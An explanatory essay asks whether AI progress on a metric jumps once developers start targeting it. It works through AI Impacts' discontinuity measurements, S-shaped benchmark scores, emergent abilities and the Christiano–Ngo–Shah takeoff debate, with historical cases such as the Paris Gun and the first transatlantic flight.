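# Does AI progress jump when a metric becomes a target?

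## What the question asks and how a jump could happen

Researchers, companies and governments track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through numbers, such as how many exam questions a system answers, how many software faults it repairs, and what an hour of its work costs. Forecasters plot past values, draw a line through them and extend it to estimate when AI might reach a level that interests or worries them. This works as long as the causes of the past trend stay in place, and one of those causes is what researchers were trying to do at the time. Researchers may later start trying to improve a number that they had only been watching, and forecasters disagree about what happens to the trend then.

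Their disagreement is part of a longer dispute about how abrupt *takeoff* will be. Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to transformative. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from the research group AI Impacts, describes some of the stakes. A sudden advance on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system able to do most of the mental work that people do) could give one party a decisive advantage over everyone else, or make the release of a single system the event that matters. Arguably, neither can happen without a large jump somewhere.

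### Metrics, benchmarks and targets

A *metric* is any quantity that people use to track progress, such as a test score, a cost or a speed. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. A metric becomes a *target* once somebody deliberately puts effort, data or computing power into improving it. That effort can come from one student or a thousand engineers, and *optimisation pressure* is how much skilled effort and money goes into improving a metric.

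Suppose a household has read its electricity meter every month for ten years without trying to use less. The reading is a metric, and it becomes a target when prices rise and the family decides to cut its use. Within a few weeks they have unplugged the second freezer in the garage, replaced the old bulbs and turned down the water heater, and the reading drops by a fifth. No technology changed that month. The savings had been available for years, but the family hadn't cared enough to make them. The next year, they find little more to save.

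The AI version is similar. A company tests its language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text) on a set of programming problems and reports the score as one line in a long table. Customers start to choose models by that score, so the company pays people to write ten thousand similar problems and trains its next model on them. That model scores much higher.

AI Impacts gives the example of the number of eight-foot unicorns made of marshmallow, which might jump if one rich person took an interest. The group leaves metrics like this out of its work on sudden progress, partly because the number would not have jumped if anybody had cared about it earlier. That is reason enough to exclude marshmallow unicorns, but it is more open to dispute for AI, where a metric that nobody works on today may still turn out to matter a great deal.

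### How to size a jump

A *discontinuity* is an advance well above the past trend, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress that it equals. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the recipe:

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, and now a new device takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed time so that catching up after a delay doesn't count as a discontinuity. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress at once, the result is zero.

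AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technological history, measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. It records only jumps of at least ten years, classing those under a century as moderate and the rest as large. A jump is robust if it clearly departs from a well-formed trend. Ten events in the survey produced jumps that were both large and robust. These measurements require judgement about which stretch of the past sets the rate, and whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential. AI Impacts leans towards exponential when the data are ambiguous, a choice that can greatly change the measured size of a jump.

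People use "jump" for three events that have different consequences. In a one-off jump, the trend line shifts up and then continues at its old slope. In a lasting change of rate, the slope steepens, with or without a jump. Sometimes a metric merely rises above zero.

A record can start rising faster without a jump, as the land speed record did. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, it went from rising 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising 164, yet AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress when it measured against linear progress across all the records. The airspeed record both jumped and started rising faster. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, beat it by 19 years' worth of progress, and from then on it rose by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16.

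Recent AI progress looks more like the aircraft. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a *composite index*, which uses many benchmarks to estimate a single capability score for each model. Some recent models are "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since September 2024 the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that are not reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four metrics. On three of the metrics, two separate straight lines predicted best, with reasoning models showing a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep.

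The difference matters to a forecaster because the gain from a jump stays the same size, while the gain from a faster rate grows every year. Three years at 14 points instead of 6 adds 24 points, which is four years of progress at the old rate. The two are also hard to tell apart early on. AI Impacts waits for two surprising points in a row before it accepts that a faster trend has begun. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested an automatic detector for accelerations on simulated data that contained none, and it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. On real data, it dated the acceleration to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models came out.

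AI Impacts' example of a metric leaving zero is the number of Xootr scooters, a particular brand, in the world. On the first day of production it went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by the formula. AI Impacts treats such cases separately and suggests looking for a broader metric that people were already tracking, since the first Xootr did very little for scooters in general and even less for transport. In AI, a score of zero can also hide progress. Ho and colleagues note that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. When such a score starts to rise, the ability behind it may have been growing for years.

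### A simple model of the jump

A little arithmetic shows how a jump could follow when people start to target a metric. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real system. A system's level on a task is the sum of two parts:

level = general ability + task-specific gain

General ability helps with every task, and it rises as developers build larger and better-trained systems. Task-specific gain comes from work on the task itself or closely related ones. This split is crude, but benchmark data show some trace of it. Ho and colleagues fitted one ability number per model to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and that number predicted most scores fairly well. But Anthropic's Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and to fall short on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did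 better than predicted on GeoBench, and one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. That seems about right, and it is also the pattern we would expect if each score were the sum of general ability and task-specific gain.

*Unexploited gain* is improvement on a metric that existing knowledge and resources would allow but that nobody has yet achieved. It accumulates while nobody targets the task, because each year's faster chips, additional data and better training methods increase what a determined team could achieve. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on whether AI will repeat the abrupt rise of humans over other apes, calls these accumulated gains an "overhang". He adds that the overhang could grow large if computing power multiplies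 the value of a good idea instead of substituting for it, because an idea found late would then immediately yield more than it would have if found early.

Teams can achieve the gain in several ways. *Post-training* is further training, after a model's initial large-scale training, to shape or add abilities. In mathematics and coding, this is often *reinforcement learning with checkable rewards*, where the model practises on tasks whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. A team can also improve the *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test, without changing the model. *Elicitation* means getting the best possible performance from an existing model through prompting, tools or light training.

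Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, offered a human parallel in his exchange with Ngo. Someone who has trained for years as a physicist needs abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity, and learns it much faster than an ordinary beginner would. A chart of their algebra skill would show a sharp jump, though a chart of their physics skill would not. If they had started with algebra before doing any physics, the algebra chart would have been smooth too. Shah's point was that the physicist hadn't overlooked algebra, but simply hadn't been trying to learn it until then.

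Suppose general ability raises the task score by 4 points a year, and 10 points of unexploited gain have accumulated. A team targets the task and gains 6 of those 10 points in six months, while general ability adds its usual 2. The score rises by 8 points instead of 2, and the extra 6 equal a year and a half of progress at the old rate. The AI Impacts formula gives the same result, 8 ÷ 4 − 0.5 = 1.5.

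A year and a half is far below the ten-year bar, which would require a surplus of 40 points. But that bar suits trends with a long history. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* takes the composite index back only to December 2021 and warns about the quality of the data before 2023. Eighteen months is nearly a third of that record. The size of a discontinuity in years also depends on how fast scores were already rising. On a task that had been gaining 1 point a year, the same 6-point surplus would be a six-year discontinuity.

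Progress after the jump depends on whether the team keeps working on the task. Suppose the 10 points had built up over five years at 2 points a year. A team that keeps working can gain those 2 points each year on top of the 4 from general ability, so the level rises by 6 points a year even after the team has used up the original 10. The result is a jump followed by a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Epoch AI found this pattern for reasoning models, though many other explanations would also fit the data. The remaining metric in Epoch AI's comparison, a programming test called WeirdML V2 that recent training had not focused on, showed no speed-up. This supports the model, but only weakly, because there was only about a year of earlier data on that test.

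If a team had worked on the task for all five years, the level would have risen by 6 every year, with no jump.

### What the score does to the jump

Nobody observes the level directly. What developers publish is a score between 0 and 100%, and a score moves unevenly. While nearly all the tasks in a benchmark are too hard, it barely stirs. It climbs steeply once typical tasks come within reach, and flattens again when few are left. Ho and colleagues describe this with an S-shaped curve, which in slightly different notation is:

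score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(level − difficulty) ÷ scale))

The difficulty is the level at which a system scores 50%. A larger scale makes the score rise more gradually, and the scale is large when a benchmark mixes easy tasks with very hard ones. With a scale of 2 points, a system that starts 6 points below the difficulty scores about 5%. Half a year of the old trend would raise its score to 12%, and adding the 6 collected points to that progress would raise it to 73%.

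The same gain in level looks quite different from other starting places:

| Starting level, relative to the midpoint | Score at the start | After six months of trend alone | After six months with targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points below | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 6 points below | 5% | 12% | 73% |
| at the midpoint | 50% | 73% | 98% |
| 4 points above | 88% | 95% | 99.8% |

In every row the level rises by 8 points, and the surplus equals a year and a half of progress. Someone who followed only the score would see a dramatic change in the second row and almost none in the first. The last row shows *saturation*, where scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates systems.

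The problem gets worse if the forecaster applies the AI Impacts formula to the score itself. In the year before the jump, the score in the second row would have risen from 0.7% to 4.7%. If the forecaster assumes linear progress of 4 percentage points a year, the jump to 73% is a discontinuity of about 16 years, well over the threshold. The same jump is about 0.9 years ahead of schedule under exponential growth, with the score rising sevenfold each year. The true surplus in the model is 1.5 years. Linear and exponential extrapolation are both ordinary methods, but here the same data gives answers that differ by a factor of nearly twenty.

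Real benchmarks have further kinks at both ends of their curves. Blind guessing gets 25% on a test with four options per question, and faulty questions can hold the best possible score below 100%. A composite index partly fixes this by placing many benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale, so that some of them will be on the steep part of their curves at any given time, but the scale's unit still depends on which benchmarks are included.

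### Tasks with many steps

Progress on a long task can look sudden even without an S-shaped curve. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. In general, the chance of completing t steps is p to the power t, where p is the chance of getting one step right.

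| Success per step | Success over 5 steps | Success over 20 steps | Steps at which success falls to about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 69 |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025): the task length at which success falls to a share s is ln(s) ÷ ln(p). This length grows sharply once the per-step accuracy, p, passes about 80%. Going from 95% to 99% makes the manageable task five times as long, though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. Ngo uses similar arithmetic for human culture, following experiments by Lewis and Laland. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90% to 95%, the expected length of the chain of people who pass it on doubles.

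Something like this happened in public with the "emergent abilities" of language models, which are skills that small models lack and large ones seem to acquire all at once. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives three-digit addition as a striking example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

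In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the marking scheme produces most of the effect. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is correct, so the score is roughly the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the power of the number of digits. Taking the cube root for three-digit answers turns the scores of 1%, 8% and 80% into per-digit success rates of 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit success rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling of model size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, which is about one doubling, and by about 13 points per doubling between 13 and 175 billion, which is nearly four. If anything, improvement slows down. This estimate is rough because the digits of a sum are not independent of one another, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own formula.

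"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are marked. The paper re-marked GPT-3 family models' answers to multiplication and addition problems by counting how many pieces of text were wrong, and scores then rose smoothly with model size instead of suddenly. Under the original all-or-nothing marking, a test with many more problems showed that small models scored a little above chance, where a short test had shown zero. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of marking.

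This doesn't explain every case. The 2025 survey lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, where performance jumped even when marking gave partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two large exam-style benchmarks during training, using the probability they gave to the right option. Improvement still began only when the training error fell below a certain point. Scores were flat and then started to rise, which resembles a metric leaving zero more than a leap. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, but only in small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. I think most would agree that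 marking explains a large share of these jumps but that some are real.

All of this evidence comes from models getting larger, without anyone starting to target a particular metric. An all-or-nothing score can therefore make steady progress look like a jump, and it will make a real jump look bigger in the same way.

The rule of p to the power t assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed and that no error is ever repaired, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment contradicts the first assumption. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named a word at each turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn declined as the task went on, and it declined faster when the researchers planted wrong answers in the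 earlier turns. Past mistakes did not affect models that reason in writing first in this way. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. Under the p to the power t rule, that improvement would require accuracy per step to rise from about 84% to 99.3%.

The mix of tasks in a benchmark can also hide the effect. A commenter on Ngo's essay objected that some skills are much easier to pass on than others, so a leap in each skill need not produce a leap in how many skills people can learn. Similarly, if a benchmark has equal shares of tasks with 1, 5, 20 and 100 steps, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% lifts the overall score from 28% to 52%. That is a large gain, but much less abrupt than the rise from 1% to 36% on the 20-step tasks alone.

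### Where the three views part

Those who expect smooth progress dispute the model's starting point. Paul Christiano, whose argument Ngo sets out to answer, says people will keep optimising AI for whatever makes it more useful. If so, somebody has been working on every task that matters, the unexploited gain never gets near 10 points, and progress over the half-year roughly matches the trend. Performance may still jump on tasks that don't matter, such as the marshmallow unicorns.

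Ngo doubts that researchers always look in the right direction. They can overlook or dismiss a simple, powerful change for years while the stock of uncollected gains grows. On this view, the open question is how large that stock is. Ten points of gain gave a surplus of a year and a half, but on the same trend AI Impacts would record a discontinuity only if the collected gain were at least 40 points. A very large jump would therefore require either a much bigger stock or a task on which progress had been slow.

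The remaining view is that the score will jump but probably not much else will. The family with the electricity meter, for example, could have lowered the reading by charging everything at the office. How much else improves depends on *transfer*, the part of a gain on one benchmark that also appears on other tests of the same ability. Suppose the system scores 73% on the targeted benchmark. A second benchmark tests the same ability, with the same difficulty and scale, but nobody has trained for it. If all 6 collected points transfer, the system scores 73% there too. If half of them do, it scores 38%, and if none do, it scores 12%, as the old trend would have predicted.

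## Why progress may be smooth where people already work on a measure

Paul Christiano's case for smooth progress is partly a reply to an argument about apes. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor a few million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and seem to work in much the same way, yet only humans have cities, vaccines and spacecraft. If a modest change to an ape's brain could make that much difference, a modest change to an AI system might too, and developers can triple a system's computing power much faster than evolution tripled the size of a brain.

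AI Impacts also argues from differences between people. Brain size varies only a little among humans and appears to correlate with intelligence, and modest differences in intelligence seem to determine who can come up with new theories in physics. This would also suggest that a slightly bigger system can be much more capable.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano, who works on AI safety, answered the ape argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argues that how many offspring a chimpanzee leaves depends very little on designing tools, doing science or building up knowledge over generations. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees far better at all of these, but the changes would not have spread because they would have brought too few extra offspring.

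What evolution selects for can also change, sometimes quickly. As an animal and its surroundings change, a skill that used to bring almost no advantage may start to bring a large one, and the easy improvements then come fast. The household with the electricity meter followed the same pattern over a much shorter period. In the simple model, the ancestors of humans gained general ability for a very long time while unexploited gain in culture and technology accumulated, and then selection began to act on it.

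Christiano answers the obvious objection that evolution always selects for fitness, and a species that took over the planet is surely fit. He argues that natural selection can't favour a skill on the grounds that distant descendants will need it. It also acts on individuals, who gain very little by passing on what they know, even when their group gains enormously.

From this he concludes that, in general, evolution gradually changes the narrow quantity it selects for, while other quantities can change extremely fast. He thinks the same is true of human technology, and that "features of the technology that aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time". AI developers will select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily, whatever happens to the other properties of their systems. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would be much more useful than a chimpanzee, because people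 would have built it to be useful.

If the rule is right, humans shouldn't outdo chimpanzees by nearly as much at the things chimpanzees evolved to do. Christiano believes that humans are clearly better at those tasks too, but that the difference is far less stark. He concedes that during training, a single AI system can go from ignoring a skill to learning it quickly, but he denies that the whole field of machine learning behaves like this. Richard Ngo is less sure than Christiano that researchers will pursue every simple and powerful change.

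Christiano also argues that we can learn only so much about intelligence from apes (quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The leap from chimpanzees to humans looks nothing like the usual course of technology. This may be because intelligence is peculiar, and small changes to it bring enormous gains, or because evolution was selecting for something else. Christiano finds the second explanation much simpler. He adds that its prior probability limits how far the leap should move anyone towards thinking that intelligence is peculiar.

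That limit follows from Bayes' rule. To update on evidence, we multiply the prior odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Let s be the chance, judged before looking at the apes, that evolution would neglect culture for ages and then suddenly favour it. In that case a leap happens even if intelligence is ordinary, so:

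likelihood ratio = P(leap if intelligence is peculiar) ÷ P(leap if intelligence is ordinary) ≤ 1 ÷ s

Someone who starts out 10% confident that intelligence is peculiar can end up at most 25% confident if they set s at one in three, and at most 69% confident if they set it at one in twenty. The choice of s therefore matters a lot, but it is hard to judge fairly because Christiano devised the story to explain a leap that everybody already knew about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his opponent in the debate, complains that Christiano's reply treats smoothness as the default without explaining where it comes from.

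Smooth progress can still be fast. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. At 3% a year, it would take over two decades. His basic reason is that a worse version of something is easier to build, so it usually comes first, and a slightly worse AGI would have nearly as large an effect as a very good one. He thinks this reasoning has held up very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

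### Two other answers to the ape argument

Katja Grace's *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), published the same day as Christiano's essay, introduced AI Impacts' collection of arguments for a jump. The collection contains nearly the same answer as his. Evolution rewarded the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term, and AI Impacts finds it quite unclear that humans are disproportionately good at that. If someone had selected for human-like success from the start, they could probably have produced a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat less capable. AI Impacts also doubts that individual intelligence explains what humans have achieved. Much of it may be due to language, which let groups share what their members worked out.

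The same reasoning applies to brain size and its AI counterpart, hardware. If extra hardware brings outsized gains for its price, developers have a strong reason to buy it early. They would probably already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI reached any given level of ability.

This reply is weaker against the argument from differences between people. Evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees, so its neglect of that ability explains less of the gap between an ordinary person and a great physicist.

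Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy for a different reason. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry over, and they change slowly. Human culture changed this by allowing each generation to teach the next. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, he estimates that it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

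On his account, the human leap came from removing one wasteful bottleneck. AI developers have no similar bottleneck to remove, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of spreading it over millions of small ones that they then delete. They train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old work would add comparatively little.

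Pope and Christiano agree that AI is unlikely to repeat the human leap, but they disagree about what caused it. If Pope is right, the leap didn't happen mainly because a neglected trait became a target, since even animals under strong selection for culture would have progressed slowly until they could teach their young. Pope also doesn't rule out a fast takeoff by other means, such as AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data.

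### Why effort leaves less room for a jump

The principle also holds without the comparison to apes. Rohin Shah expects a discontinuity to be less likely where people have put in more effort, because they will already have taken more of the easy gains. He points out that AI has been a field for about 60 years and that people put a lot of effort into building powerful systems.

The simple model gives a rough idea of how this works. Suppose that new task-specific gains become available at 2 points a year, as before. The amount lying uncollected is then roughly:

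stock = rate at which gains become available × average time before somebody collects them

If gains go uncollected for five years on average, the stock is 10 points. If a hundred teams are looking and gains go uncollected for only six months, the stock is 1 point. On a task that improves by 6 points a year, even a team that collected that 1 point in a single day would be only two months ahead of the trend.

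Progress may also be smooth because most technologies combine many small innovations, and a product usually works tolerably well with some of them missing. When many teams approach a problem from different directions, somebody will sell a version with, say, nine of ten innovations before anybody has all ten.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that new gains become available gradually. If a scientific discovery made 100 points available overnight, a field with many teams working on the measure would achieve them sooner than a field with few, so its scores would jump more sharply. Existing effort keeps earlier gains from building up unused, but it can't do much to smooth out a very large new one.

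Effort can also rise suddenly, and progress may rise with it. Soon after the release of GPT-3 in 2020, an estimate in the online discussion where Shah set out his view compared the largest AI projects, at about $100 million, with a five-year American crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The programme would have cost about $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much. But the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing so quickly that the extra spending would have put AI only a little under four years ahead of its trend.

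### What AI Impacts found in older technologies

If the smooth view is right, quantities that people worked on hard should have jumped less often than quantities they neglected. The fullest evidence comes from AI Impacts' survey of technological history. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) reports the survey's results after it had grown to 38 trends (37 by another count in the same post).

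The trends were not a random sample. AI Impacts had offered bounties in 2015 for suggestions of sudden progress, and it largely investigated cases that looked likely to be discontinuous. Its researchers looked briefly into each suggestion, then gathered data on the promising ones. Of the trends they gathered data on, 32% contained at least one robust jump of more than a century's progress. Grace treats that figure as, at best, an upper limit on the chance of finding such a jump in an arbitrary trend.

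The table lists the ten events behind those jumps. The size of the Paris Gun jump comes from AI Impacts' (2015) list of its case studies, and the sizes of the telegraph cable jumps come from *AI Impacts*, a forum digest of the same work.

| Event | Measure that jumped | What changed | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 m to 62.5 m | over 100 |
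| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About five times the weight of any earlier ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | Over a week by ship, then hours by cable | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | A working cable again, after the first failed | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of an object | About 25 miles, when a balloon had reached about 4.5 miles in 1803 | 227 |
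| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About four times the fastest liner | over 100 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | A span far outside the earlier record | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power relative to TNT | About 2 to about 4,500 | over 100 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 14 hours to 24 minutes, Moscow to New York | over 100 |
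| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | About 30 to over 90 kelvin | over 100 |

Some of these jumps did little to improve usefulness. The *Great Eastern* was the project of one engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, who made size his target without market demand for it. The ship apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for four decades. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

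Grace then classed 16 of the trends as "product features", meaning good things about a product that aren't its main point, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, while the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7. For large discontinuities alone, the averages were 2 and 0.3. Christiano would predict this difference, because people generally put less work into side features than into the main purpose of a product.

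Some of the counted jumps are not robust, though, and some come from the choice of curve. Two records of Royal Navy warship size contained eight and eleven discontinuities against the usual straight or exponential lines, but would contain none against a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply towards a fixed date. If both records belong to the 16 and we drop all nineteen jumps, the average falls from 4.6 to about 3.4, which is still nearly five times the figure for the other metrics.

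Selection is harder to correct for. People usually nominate a case with something particular in mind. They may suggest ship size because of one enormous ship, and syphilis because penicillin is famous. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths or in the effectiveness of treatment when penicillin arrived, partly because the previous drug had already been a great improvement. If people tend to nominate features for visible jumps and other measures for their importance, the comparison would support the smooth view even if effort made no difference.

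Engineers can also work very hard on a product feature, such as a gun's firing rate. Testing the view properly would require an estimate of the effort behind each measure before it jumped. Grace's list of questions that the survey had not answered includes whether trends jump less when more effort goes more directly into maximising them.

Several measures that people pursued directly improved smoothly. The energies that particle accelerators reached rose fairly steadily, as did the amount of data that communication systems could carry over a distance. Nuclear weapons were over a thousand times as powerful as earlier explosives of the same weight, but they were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive effect. Although Grace calls the cost estimates very uncertain, they fit Christiano's claim that the value people get from a technology changes less abruptly than its individual properties.

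The survey had only two trends from AI, and neither showed a substantial discontinuity. Chess programs improved so steadily that a 2008 data point four years ahead of the trend stands out. (An older AI Impacts page dates the jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years.) AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in image recognition, was only a few years ahead of earlier winners of the ImageNet contest. In both cases people had been competing directly on the measure.

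The chess result is good evidence for the smooth view. AlexNet is weaker evidence, because the ImageNet record was so short that a few years' progress could be a large share of the whole record. Extending the ImageNet trend to forecast the next winner would have given a badly wrong forecast.

### A gun and an aeroplane

The Paris Gun is close to a pure case of progress on a neglected measure, in this case altitude. Germany built it in the First World War to frighten Parisians by shelling their city from 75 miles away. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and could hit only something as big as a city. Altitude was a by-product of range, since a shell that travels so far also has to climb very high. This one reached about 25 miles, far above the roughly 4.5 miles that AI Impacts records for a balloon in 1803.

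Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but nobody had thought it worth building. If so, the 227-year jump measures how long the possibility had gone unused, and is weak evidence of how fast artillery was improving.

People did care about how high a person could go, and that record looks different from the one for objects. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) finds only one discontinuity of more than ten years since 1800, in 1961, when Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight put the record 23 years ahead of trend. The comparison is loose because the record for objects starts earlier and includes two very large jumps from early balloons.

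The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is harder to reconcile with the view that progress is smooth where people already work on a measure. People were already trying to cross the ocean faster. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years, and the fastest held a title, the Blue Riband. Then, in 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner.

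Crossing the ocean also required range, which explains the jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which liners averaged by 1909. If it could have carried enough fuel to cross the ocean, it would have been six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and a crossing needed about 1,600 miles. Until they could fly that far, none of their gains in speed appeared in the transatlantic record. Growth of about 9% a year would have quadrupled the Wrights' speed by 1919. An ordinary trend in one measure can therefore produce a large jump in another.

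Missiles followed the same course, and the jump was larger because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight and so must start very fast to cross an ocean. Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires a starting speed of at least about 7,000 knots, which in the 1950s was enough for a jump of hundreds of years' progress. She adds that an observer could plausibly have predicted the jump by watching rocket speeds rise faster than aircraft speeds.

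These cases limit the smooth view. Decades of work on a measure can steadily improve one technology while a rival develops unnoticed, below some threshold, and then overtakes it in a single step. The view still holds if we apply it to aircraft speed and range separately, but somebody who cared only about crossing the Atlantic would have seen a sudden change.

### Fifty technologies and Shah's reply

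Another forecaster tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology. The forecaster read the Wikipedia entry for most of them and judged whether progress in each had ever been discontinuous. The answer was yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) seemed to have had a big discontinuity.

This sample is broader, but its judgements are much less certain. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies. The forecaster had marked seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts' measurements confirmed three of the eight. The forecaster had already assumed that about a third of the big jumps would be confirmed on closer study, which gives an estimate of 4 technologies in 50, or 8%. Neither sample shows how to treat a whole field, because a field as wide as robotics has many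 places where a jump could occur, and most of those jumps might not matter.

Shah accepts 24% as a reasonable chance that a field will have a big discontinuity at some point in its history. His estimate for AI is far lower, below 5% before allowing for the possibility that his whole approach is mistaken. One reason is that he is estimating the chance of a huge jump around the time AI reaches human level, and most jumps in a field's history would happen at other times. He also relies on the effort argument, which he checked against the supposed discontinuities.

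| Technology | How Shah reads it |
|---|---|
| Aviation | A start from zero, with few people working on it and little effect at first |
| Printing | A real jump, partly because little effort went into better methods |
| Car production | Unsurprising, since hardly anybody had yet tried to speed it up |
| Petroleum | Consumption jumped, but nobody was trying to maximise consumption |
| Radar | More effort brought more progress |
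| Radio | Very fast progress through frequent innovations |
| Aluminium | Probably a jump of the kind that matters for AI |
| Rockets | Apparently a jump of the kind that matters, on something people plausibly cared about |
| Nuclear weapons | A jump from new physics, with huge effort and huge effects |

Printing shows how easy it is to mistake work in a field for effort to improve it. Shah estimates that when the press appeared, Europe was producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year with about 25,000 person-years of labour. Presumably very few of the people copying books were looking for a better way to do it. He compares this with machine translation, where research spending is tiny next to what people pay for translation. A measure can matter to a whole industry and still have a lot of room for improvement. AI Impacts didn't count printing as a robust jump in book prices, because prices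 seem to have fallen about as sharply not long before, when paper replaced parchment.

Shah admits that he knows very little about most of these technologies. He may also be explaining each case after the fact, since it is easy to say of almost any invention, once it has arrived, that not enough people were working on it. He tries to quantify the effort only for printing.

One commenter objected that, with enough old records and hindsight, some quantity behind nearly any upheaval will look smooth. In this view, the important question is whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships may have grown steadily for centuries, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. This doesn't refute Christiano, who is talking about a trend that people can measure, but it does mean that a smooth trend would be little comfort to anyone who wasn't following it.

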